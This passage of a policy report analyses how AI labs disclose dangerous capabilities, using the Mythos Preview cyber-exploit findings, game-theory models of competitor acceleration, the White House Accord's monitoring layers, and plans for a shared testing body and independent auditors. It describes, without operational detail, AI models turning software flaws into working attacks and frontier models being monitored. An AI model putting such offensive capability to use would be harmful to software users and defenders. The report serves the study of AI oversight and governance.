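The company also published direct evidence of its progress. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

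Other labs could also copy the test method. Mythos Preview was too capable for most of Anthropic's older cyber tests, so the company had it look for unknown flaws in real software, since it could not have memorised those flaws. Each copy worked in an isolated environment with a program's source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. Different copies started with different files, and another copy checked their reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99 percent of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet.

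### How competitors responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview, as Ding recounts. Two days after the warning, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. On April 14 the company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests, and offered it to vetted defenders. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the model as "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos."

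OpenAI released a stronger general model, GPT-5.5, on April 23. Its system card describes a cyber test that OpenAI added to the ones it had used for GPT-5.4. The model searched for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and tried to exploit them, sometimes for several days. It found promising flaws but produced no complete attack, so OpenAI rated its cyber skills "High" rather than "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave that model the same rating in July, two months before GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical".

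The new test resembles Anthropic's. If OpenAI added it because of the Mythos warning, this was crowding in. But OpenAI also needed a realistic test to rule out a "Critical" rating for a stronger model under its safety framework. A model gets that rating if it can attack many well-defended real systems without human help.

Much of OpenAI's other activity began before the warning. It started its access program for defenders in February. In late March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that the company had finished the first main stage of training a model code-named Spud and expected to have a very strong model within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5. Outside testers began biology tests of GPT-5.5 on April 2. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)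 presents GPT-5.4-Cyber as preparation for OpenAI's own upcoming models and does not mention Mythos.

According to The Information, Anthropic accidentally published a blog post with details of Mythos in late March. Any reaction by competitors could therefore have started before the April 7 warning.

Cyber skills were also improving quickly across the industry. In February, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute found the two models about equally capable and considers such skills increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. OpenAI could therefore have reached the same level without any information from Anthropic.

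Google's response is just as hard to interpret. In May it widened access to CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and fixes software flaws. The Verge Today's *Google wants to compete with anthropics mythos* (2026) describes many companies as following Anthropic's lead, but Google had first shown CodeMender the previous October. Woo's *Google Pitches Its AI Coding Tools as the Cost-Effective Option* points out that Google released no new top model at the May event to compete with Mythos.

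Ding concludes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Showing this would require comparing what OpenAI did with what it had planned before it heard about Mythos, and separating faster work on new capabilities from wider access for defenders, which doesn't necessarily add to the danger.

The evidence is clearer that labs can react quickly to news of a competitor's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI launched a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. However, those rumours included no safety warning that might have made OpenAI more cautious.

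### An older disagreement

By 2023, some AI researchers were already worried that sharing test results before a release would alert competitors to new products. Competitors might then rush their own releases, or discover that they were behind and neglect safety to catch up. This worry drew on work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who model how information about competitors affects risk-taking in technology races. One proposed remedy was for labs to report misbehaviour promptly but report dangerous capabilities only when a model crossed a high threshold, saving the details for its release.

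Paul Christiano, whose research center started the testing group that became METR, took the opposite view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He argued that developers and governments that underestimate AI take too few precautions, while the people pushing hardest for progress already know what models can do. He also thought that faster progress today would use up easy improvements and slow progress later. For software that turns language models into agents, he guessed that each day gained now would lead to half a day's delay later.

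The Mythos case partly supports Christiano. OpenAI was about to release a comparable model, so it probably had less to learn from the warning than banks, governments and software companies did. But Christiano was writing about existing models, whereas Anthropic was describing one it had not released. He also argued that time becomes more valuable as AI grows more powerful. By that reasoning, a warning that speeds up research in 2026 does more harm than one that did so in 2023.

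### When a lab decides to warn

Ding's model shows how a competitor might react to a warning even if the warning includes no test scores. Its players are a lab that has just tested its AI model, a competitor, and defenders who can fix flaws or restrict access. In Ding's numerical example, the test has a 20 percent chance of producing proof of a hazard. The lab also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has a valuable lead that the competitor could still overcome. Labs that find a hazard are advanced 70 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent of labs that don't.

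The events then unfold in this order:

1. The lab learns how much a warning would cost to prepare, for example to have the evidence checked and remove details that could help attackers. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.
2. If the lab has found a hazard, it either warns the public or stays silent. The warning proves that the hazard exists but does not reveal whether the lab is advanced.
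3. Defenders act on any warning. The competitor either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, perhaps by starting a training run early.

A warning is worth 4 to the lab before costs. If the competitor accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1, because the advanced lab has a bigger lead to protect. If x is the probability that the competitor accelerates after a warning, an advanced lab warns when its preparation cost is below 4 − 3x, and another lab warns when its cost is below 4 − x.

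The competitor gains 10 from accelerating if the lab is advanced and nothing otherwise. It loses 3 by accelerating, plus another 3 if the hazard is real, because haste is then more likely to cause an accident that would hurt the competitor too. After a warning, accelerating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the lab is advanced exceeds 60 percent.

If the competitor never accelerated, advanced labs and other labs would each report a third of their hazards. Advanced labs would then issue 70 percent of all warnings, so the competitor would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, advanced labs would report only 8 percent of their hazards and other labs 25 percent. Advanced labs would then issue only 44 percent of all warnings, so the competitor would not want to accelerate.

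The equilibrium lies between these extremes, where exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced labs and the competitor has no preference between accelerating and not. At that point, the competitor accelerates after 61 percent of warnings, advanced labs report 18 percent of their hazards, and other labs report 28 percent. The percentages depend on invented payoffs, but in Ding's model advanced labs withhold more than other labs whenever warnings cause any acceleration. The pattern could reverse if an advanced lab's lead were too large to overcome, because news of it would discourage the competitor.

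### Paying labs to warn

A government could subsidise warnings, but the competitor might respond to a warning by accelerating. In the example, the defenders' work after a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while acceleration raises it by 4. A warning therefore lowers the risk on average only if it causes acceleration less than 75 percent of the time.

| Value of a warning to the lab, including any subsidy | Hazards reported by advanced labs | Hazards reported by other labs | Warnings followed by acceleration | Change in accidents per 100,000 cases |
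|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −20 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −39 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −24 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +77 |

Without a subsidy, a lab benefits from warning only because an accident would hurt it too, so it won't warn if it expects acceleration to add more risk than the defenders remove. Voluntary warnings therefore always lower the risk of an accident in this version of the model, even though some cause acceleration. But most labs don't warn, because a warning that protects everyone is worth only 0.75 to the lab that issues it. When that value is below 1, there is also a second equilibrium in which no lab warns, because each expects its competitor to treat any warning as a sign of advanced research.

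A modest subsidy leads to more warnings and fewer accidents. But once a warning is worth more than about 5 to the lab, warnings cause more accidents than they prevent. A regulator might not notice, because the share of warnings from advanced labs stays at 60 percent while acceleration becomes more common. Ding finds that a subsidy helps only if the lab would bear a small enough share of an accident's cost, because otherwise the lab already has enough reason to warn.

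Publicity can have the same effect as a subsidy. If Altman was right and Anthropic expected its warning to attract customers, its willingness to publish does not show that the warning reduced the risk. The same is true if a warning protects a lab's own customers but endangers other people by speeding up a rival.

Compulsory publication would do worse than any of the subsidies in the table. If every lab had to report every hazard, 70 percent of reports would come from advanced labs, so the competitor would always accelerate and there would be 200 more accidents per 100,000 cases. But if the defenders could lower the risk by 5 percentage points instead of 3, the same rule would prevent 200 accidents. So the case for publishing warnings depends heavily on how much they help defenders lower the risk.

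### Warning defenders in confidence

Acceleration becomes much rarer if labs can also warn defenders privately. Suppose a private warning reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the lab instead of 4. An advanced lab then gains only 0.25 by going public, and it loses 3 if the competitor accelerates. It will warn privately if the chance of acceleration is above 0.25/3, or about 8 percent.

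If the competitor were more than 8 percent likely to accelerate after a public warning, every advanced lab would warn in confidence. Only less advanced labs would then warn publicly, and the competitor would have no reason to accelerate. The chance therefore settles at 8 percent, down from 61 percent. About a third of the advanced labs that report a hazard do so in confidence, and the rest do so publicly.

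Both kinds of lab also report more hazards, with advanced labs reporting 31 percent and the others 33 percent. Together, the two channels prevent 159 accidents per 100,000 cases, compared with 24 for public warnings alone. A confidential channel alone would prevent 125, because it would cause no acceleration but defenders would do less.

This assumes that the competitor never learns of a confidential warning, which would be hard to ensure. In the North Sea, oil companies behaved as if they saw most of their rivals' secret results. Some of the best-placed defenders against AI cyber attacks are also competitors. Google, for example, received access to Mythos Preview to protect its software, and it could hardly have used the model for that without learning how capable it was.

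Anthropic combined the two approaches by announcing the danger publicly and sending details of the flaws privately to the people who could fix them. This kept the details from attackers but still revealed Anthropic's progress to competitors. To hide its progress as well, Anthropic would have had to leave out the test scores and perhaps its own name, and software companies might then have taken the warning less seriously.

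### Labs that test less to protect their lead

Ding's model assumes the lab has already run its test, so it can't show whether fear of helping a competitor would discourage testing. Ding refers to Friehe and Schulte's work on disclosure rules for that question. A simple example shows how this fear could discourage testing.

Suppose a test would save a lab $3 million on average, after paying for the test, by helping it choose the right safeguards. The test has a 20 percent chance of revealing a hazard. If the lab published that result, a competitor would speed up and the lab would lose $25 million, so having to publish would cost the lab $5 million on average. The lab would run the test and keep the result secret if it could, but it wouldn't test if it had to publish, because testing would then leave it $2 million worse off on average.

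The competitor in this example uses the lab's result to decide how fast to work, not to avoid a test of its own, so it isn't free-riding. But labs still supply less information, and the drop is largest among advanced labs, which have the most to lose and whose models are most likely to be dangerous. Charging competitors for test results, as pesticide companies do, would solve this problem only if the payment covered the lost lead as well as the cost of the test.

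The model also leaves out the competitor's own testing. A warning might lead the competitor to test its own AI for the same hazard, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.5. But if the competitor also speeds up development, it has less time for all its tests, including this one. Its total testing could therefore fall even though the warning made one test more valuable.

Ding suggests measuring how often labs withhold warnings by comparing their public warnings with confidential records of all their tests, which labs would have to give to an oversight body or an outside evaluator. This comparison would reveal hazards that a lab found and kept quiet about, but not hazards it chose not to look for.

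## The White House Accord and a shared testing body

If every lab has to run a test, no lab can avoid bad news by skipping it. In September 2026, six American companies promised President Trump that they would monitor their most advanced models and have outsiders check the monitoring. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a standards body that might test models for the whole industry.

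### The accord's four layers

The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. Besides Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the signatories are Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies should set up for frontier models:

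1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber attacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
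4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether governments should later turn the measures into law, but for now it has no legal force and no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

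None of the four layers requires a company to publish its results. The auditors report to the board, so competitors can't use an audit in place of their own tests, but they can't learn from it either. The public has little way of telling whether a company has kept its promise.

The four layers don't spread the cost of testing, since each company finds its own auditor. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording under which the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company could therefore pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The layers also list dangers to monitor but no particular tests, so a company could drop a test after a rival's model had passed it.

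Government testing in the United States is also voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. When taxpayers pay for a test, no lab gains by waiting for another lab to pay for it. But a lab might still rely on the government's test instead of running its own. Reports shared through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information, could have the same effect.

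### The planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street. It is a private non-profit that charges its members fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

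AI companies would likewise pay for the testing body Hassabis proposes, and the federal government would oversee it. At first, labs would share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that once the body's assessment had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass it to be offered in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

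Amodei proposed something stronger, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because a government agency could block a model's release from the first day.

The three labs are now planning a testing body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be weaker than either proposal because it would have no government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the labs had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September the labs hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027, but there was no public sign of a launch by early December.

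*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for incident reports, specify how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that the Commerce Department's AI testing center lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. SAFA's membership rules and enforcement powers were also undecided.

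### What a fee changes

Suppose a new set of tests costs $12 million to develop and is worth $5 million to each of six labs, after the cost of running it. No lab would pay for it alone. If all six split the cost, each pays $2 million and gains $3 million. But if the tests are public, a lab that refuses to pay while the other five fund them gains the full $5 million.

Labs could drop out in this way until only three were paying, at $4 million each. None of those three would leave, because the remaining two would have to pay $6 million each for tests worth $5 million to each of them, and the project would collapse. The best outcome for a lab is to be one of the three that don't pay. If too many labs refuse to pay in the hope of that outcome, nobody develops the tests.

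A compulsory fee removes the temptation to let others pay for testing, because each member owes $2 million whether or not it uses the tests. The fee also makes publication less harmful to the incentive to test. Unlike a trader in the Grossman-Stiglitz model, a body funded by fees can publish everything it learns without losing income.

That works only if labs can't easily leave. A voluntary body could keep its tests secret from non-members, but then it would test fewer models. Hassabis's second stage would give labs a better reason to stay, because they would need the body's approval to sell their models in the United States.

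A member lab may skip the tests even after paying its fee. If running them on a new model costs $1 million, and a similar rival model has just passed, the lab might value its own result at only $700,000 and not run them. A duty to test each model forbids this. It also covers labs that would skip a test because most of the harm would fall on other people, or because they feared the result. Chemical regulators likewise combine cost sharing with a duty to supply data, although they let companies share test results as well as costs.

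A duty to test doesn't oblige a lab to act on what it finds. A lab that would bear only a small part of the damage from an unsafe model might release it even after it failed the test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." The tools she lists include a requirement to fix deficiencies and a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports her comments and several other plans for outside testing.

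One of these is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require labs to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI supports it. Elon Musk instead wants competitors, including three or four Chinese companies, to test one another's models before release. A competitor has little reason to overlook flaws in a rival's model, but it might exaggerate them, and it would get an early look at the product. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by November California had proposed independent monitors inside labs, and the FRONTIER Act had a new draft.

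### Shared blind spots and easy tests

If every lab relies on one evaluator, they all miss whatever it misses. Suppose five labs' models have the same flaw, and any one tester has a 20 percent chance of overlooking it. If the labs test separately and warn one another, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03 percent, compared with 20 percent if they all rely on one body. Real testers use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so separate tests would help less than this, but probably still a lot.

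A shared body looks better when compared with five labs that keep their findings secret. On average, one of those five labs would release its model without knowing about the flaw. If pooled money cut the shared body's chance of missing the flaw to 5 percent, the average would fall to 0.25 models, but whenever the body missed the flaw, all five labs would release their models without knowing about it.

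The safest arrangement is therefore for labs to keep running their own tests and use the common ones as a minimum. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of Claude, the automatic grader tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. A mistake like that in a compulsory test would distort every lab's results, which is a reason for caution about relying on a single method.

Members may also want the tests to be easy. Under the plan, SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and what its members' own promises require of them, without a government agency overseeing it as FINRA has. It could set a low standard for everyone, or one that its founders can afford to meet but smaller competitors can't. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear the second possibility, especially for open-source developers.

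The working group did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to take part in the first round of assessments, though they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. Until then, they could use SAFA's published test methods for free. This is unfair to the members, but the public benefits when outsiders use the methods to test their models. It would be worse if outsiders skipped the tests and used the time to overtake labs that were waiting for their results. A compulsory test for every model sold in the country would prevent that, at least among companies that want to sell there.

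### Making auditors independent

Auditors who depend on the labs for work have a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for independent assessments, recommends standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors. One way could be for companies to pay fees into a common fund. If the fund chose the auditor, the auditor would not lose a client by writing a critical report.

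The proposal defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as the starting point for all frontier AI. The second is the near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company instead of a single model. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

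The terms of the White House Accord's third layer don't specify how deep outside audits should go. A company could meet them with a shallow audit, and without publication a competitor or customer could hardly tell it from a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that reports state their level of assurance and that companies or auditors publish at least a summary or a redacted version. An audit's conclusions would also lapse once their assumptions no longer held, so a lab could not keep relying on an old result after changing its model.

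The auditors would also need oversight, for which the proposal suggests a non-profit modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. SAFA would take on part of this role without the government's approval, and its founders would be among the companies that the auditors examine.

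### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that pay for tests together have to be careful about what else they agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat some, such as price fixing, as always illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that joint testing is easier to defend under antitrust law. An agreement to pause development after a model fails a safety test is much harder to defend, because a court could see it as a plan to restrict output. Hassabis's body would therefore be safer legally when it tested models than when it coordinated a slowdown. An agreement among labs not to release a model until it passed would probably be harder to defend than joint testing but easier than a pause.

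The law could also protect the public from a bad testing agreement. If the members agreed not to test more than the common standard required, they would give up competing on safety.

Companies have had little official guidance on the limits since December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests restoring the guidelines with explicit protection for AI safety research. Congress could also extend a law that reduces the legal risk of joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. A third option is an antitrust exemption like the one for companies that share information about cyber threats.

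Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company doesn't think it needs a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about certain dangers, such as biological threats and loss of control over AI. An exemption for sharing information would help companies exchange incident reports and test results, but it wouldn't help them agree to delay a model.

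### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Agreements about speed matter because testing alone may not slow a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one lab that holds back with a rule that binds every lab. The paper's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

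A slower lab gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but it also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy all three labs' stakes. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers this sum by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = one half, the result is about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, it is just r, or 0.25 points. All labs then slow down together, so nobody loses ground in the contest, and the rule counts the full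 danger instead of one lab's third of it.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
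| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three racing labs slowed to the pace of the common rule and the other two kept their speed, Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 61 percent. In the model, the other two also slow down somewhat, so the benefit is larger, but still much smaller than that of a common rule. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

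Gan argues that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more safety work. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54 percent, even though the labs respond by putting all the rest into capabilities. A required test before release might not slow the labs much either, since they can work on their next models while they wait for the results.

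The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities and chooses κ to produce that figure. If the racing period were shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce it. The benefit of delay depends on safety research making later models less dangerous. Without that, even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

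In this model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, so all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Ding's model, by contrast, a warning can prompt a competitor to speed up because it reveals a lead that the competitor can still overcome. Complete publication would leave no such lead. But real labs keep some research private and publish the rest late, and foreign competitors could use whatever they publish.
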